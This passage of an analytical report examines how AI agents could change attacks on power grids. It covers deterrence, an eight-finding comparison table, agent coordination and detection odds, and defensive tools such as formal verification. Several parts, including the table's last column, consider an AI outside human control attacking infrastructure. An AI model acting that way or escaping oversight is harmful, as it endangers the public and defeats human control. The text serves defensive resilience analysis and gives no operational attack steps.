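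Refusing to give in matters only against an attacker who wants concessions. An AI outside human control is a special case, because people's refusal could be decisive if it still needed them to run power stations or repair its computers, but would otherwise change nothing.

Restraint was never very reliable, even with human attackers. President Zelenskyy said Russia attacked Ukrainian energy sites 76 times within a week after President Trump announced an "energy ceasefire" in October 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine races to secure energy supplies ahead of winter*. That is almost 11 attacks a day, only slightly below the autumn average. Yet Russia avoided direct strikes on nuclear power stations, and Iran varied its targets according to how its neighbours behaved.

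Automation weakens restraint mainly by reducing the attacker's losses, since a failed login by an AI agent doesn't kill anyone on the attacker's side, as a failed bombing raid can. Threats can still deter a government that uses agents if the victim can identify that government, but they may not deter an AI outside human control.

### The eight findings compared

The table assumes that AI agents choose the targets and learn from each attack. The physical and digital columns apply when people direct the agents.

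| Finding | What it assumes about the attacker | Physical attack | Digital attack | AI outside human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers misjudge what is critical | Lacks data or analysis | Weaker, though good data stay hard to get | Mostly fails if agents can read the operator's files | As for digital attack |
| Pauses let repair win | Runs short of weapons or access | Holds while weapons are scarce | Uncertain: attempts are cheap, but nobody has shown repeated damage | Weaker: politics would not bring a pause |
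| Slack and substitution absorb loss | Cannot hit the substitutes too | Holds until stocks and spares run out | Stocks hold, but substitutes may fail together | As for digital attack |
| Dispersal protects | Has few weapons, each reaching one site | Weaker against mass-produced drones | Fails where units share software | As for digital attack |
| Manual operation restores service | Leaves equipment intact at most sites | Little use | Holds where staff and manual controls exist | Holds on the same conditions |
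| Help comes from unattacked places | Cannot or will not attack helpers | Holds while helpers are out of reach or off limits | Weaker: can strike many countries at once | May fail |
| People cooperate and refuse to give in | Wants concessions (for refusal to matter) | Holds, but does not restore power | Probably holds, though false messages could do harm | Refusal matters only if the AI needs people |
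| Attackers stop from cost, fear or politics | Has something to lose | Weaker if weapons get cheaper | Much weaker on cost, and fear depends on identification | No evidence |

No finding fails in every column. The digital columns contain the most failures, but nobody has yet tested those failures in a long campaign. The evidence on physical attack comes from real wars, and AI changes less there.

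### Can teams of agents coordinate a large attack?

To black out a large region for a week, attackers would have to prepare dozens or hundreds of sites and then strike them together. Coordinating the strikes is easy because malware can be set to run at a chosen time, as it was in Ukraine in April 2022. Preparing the sites has been hard, and AI would have a different effect on each part of Maschmeyer's trade-off between speed, intensity and control.

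AI agents should ease the conflict between speed and intensity. A human team that needs 19 months to prepare attacks on three power companies cannot prepare attacks on 100 in that time without many more experts. An attacker with enough agents can assign a separate group to each company, so preparing all 100 attacks takes little longer than preparing the slowest one.

Every additional intrusion still increases the risk that somebody notices. Suppose that attackers are inside 100 companies, that each company has a 2% chance per month of discovering them, and that one discovery alerts all the others. The chance that nobody notices within a month is 0.98 to the power of 100, or 13%. Agents that finish the work in three days would have an 82% chance of staying hidden. But if agents are ten times as likely as skilled people to set off an alarm, that chance falls to 11%, which cancels the benefit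 of working faster. These rates are invented, but they show why the noisiness of current agents matters so much. They also show why defenders gain by warning each other quickly, since otherwise one company's discovery protects only that company.

AI has shown less ability to control industrial processes than to carry out other parts of an attack. Methods that work on office computers may transfer to industrial ones, but to cause lasting damage, attackers must also know how a particular plant will react, and they can rarely practise on it. Thapa and colleagues reviewed 226 sources, mostly from before 2026, and found stronger evidence for attacks in which AI assists people or works partly on its own than for AI disabling infrastructure independently. AI agents have since become much better at breaking into simulated industrial systems, so the review may understate what they can do.

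AI has therefore probably weakened the trade-off between speed and intensity for attackers who settle for briefly disrupting many weak sites, but the available evidence doesn't yet show this for attackers who want a long blackout. An AI could avoid much of this work by gaining access to many grid companies through a shared supplier, as the makers of NotPetya did.

### What AI offers defenders

Companies with the strongest AI models can give defenders access first. According to CSIS, Anthropic's Project Glasswing offered more than 150 companies and the American government $100 million in credits to search their own software for flaws with Claude Mythos before its general release. AI can also write and test patches, so they are ready sooner, but it can't ensure that power station operators install them.

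A more lasting approach is to prove that a program does not have certain flaws. Formal verification means writing a mathematical proof about what a program can do and having a computer check every step. Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), written with the company Theorem, reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years.

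The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) expected something like this in *Prediction*. If an AI writes an invalid proof, a small, well-tested program rejects it and the AI has to try again. People therefore don't need to trust the AI, but they do need to check that it has proved the statement they intended.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the October proofs apply to 239 small programs that Google's OSS-Fuzz project uses to test the libraries, so they cover less than the number of libraries may suggest. Each proof shows that the program will not crash on any input below 64 megabytes, within a mathematical model of one type of chip and operating system. This rules out an important class of flaws, including many that let attackers take over a computer. The proofs would not have helped with the factory-default passwords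 in Poland, and they don't cover the old controllers in waterworks and power stations, whose owners often cannot replace the software.

Defenders may gain more, and sooner, from faster fault-finding. At the smaller Polish heating plant, an AI that read the logs might have identified the attack within hours instead of months. How much this shortens an outage depends on how long the rest of the repair takes. Finding the fault in one hour instead of six would cut a 12-hour repair to seven hours, but it would barely shorten an outage in which the plant has to wait a year for a transformer.

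If many utilities rely on the same defensive AI model or supplier, an attacker who corrupts it could mislead all of them, which would be another common-mode failure. Thapa and colleagues consider this plausible, though only 23 of their sources deal with failures spreading between systems. Utilities can limit the danger by restricting what the AI may do without approval and keeping a way to work without it.

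### Who expects to gain

Those who expect defenders to gain an advantage mostly work on software. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that companies could stop racing to fix one flaw after another if AI made proofs cheap enough. Once a proof has excluded a type of flaw, an attacker cannot find one by trying harder or using a better model. Galois sells formal verification and Anthropic sells the model that wrote the proofs, so both have an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound for verified programs.

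Thapa and colleagues expect attackers to benefit more from AI than defenders, at least for now. An attacker can try an unreliable tool and move on if it fails. A utility has to test the tool first, train its staff, and make sure a false alarm will not shut down a working plant. Maschmeyer expected AI to help both sides and leave the trade-off in place.

These predictions conflict less than they seem to because they concern different equipment and periods. Verified software can protect new inverters, batteries and controllers before anyone installs them. Equipment already in use may stay in service for decades, and attackers can target it now. In the next few years, attackers are therefore likely to gain most at small utilities with old equipment and few staff, while large operators that can replace software and disconnect weak devices may become safer. Whether defenders gain the advantage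 later depends on how quickly owners replace old equipment, which money and regulation largely determine.
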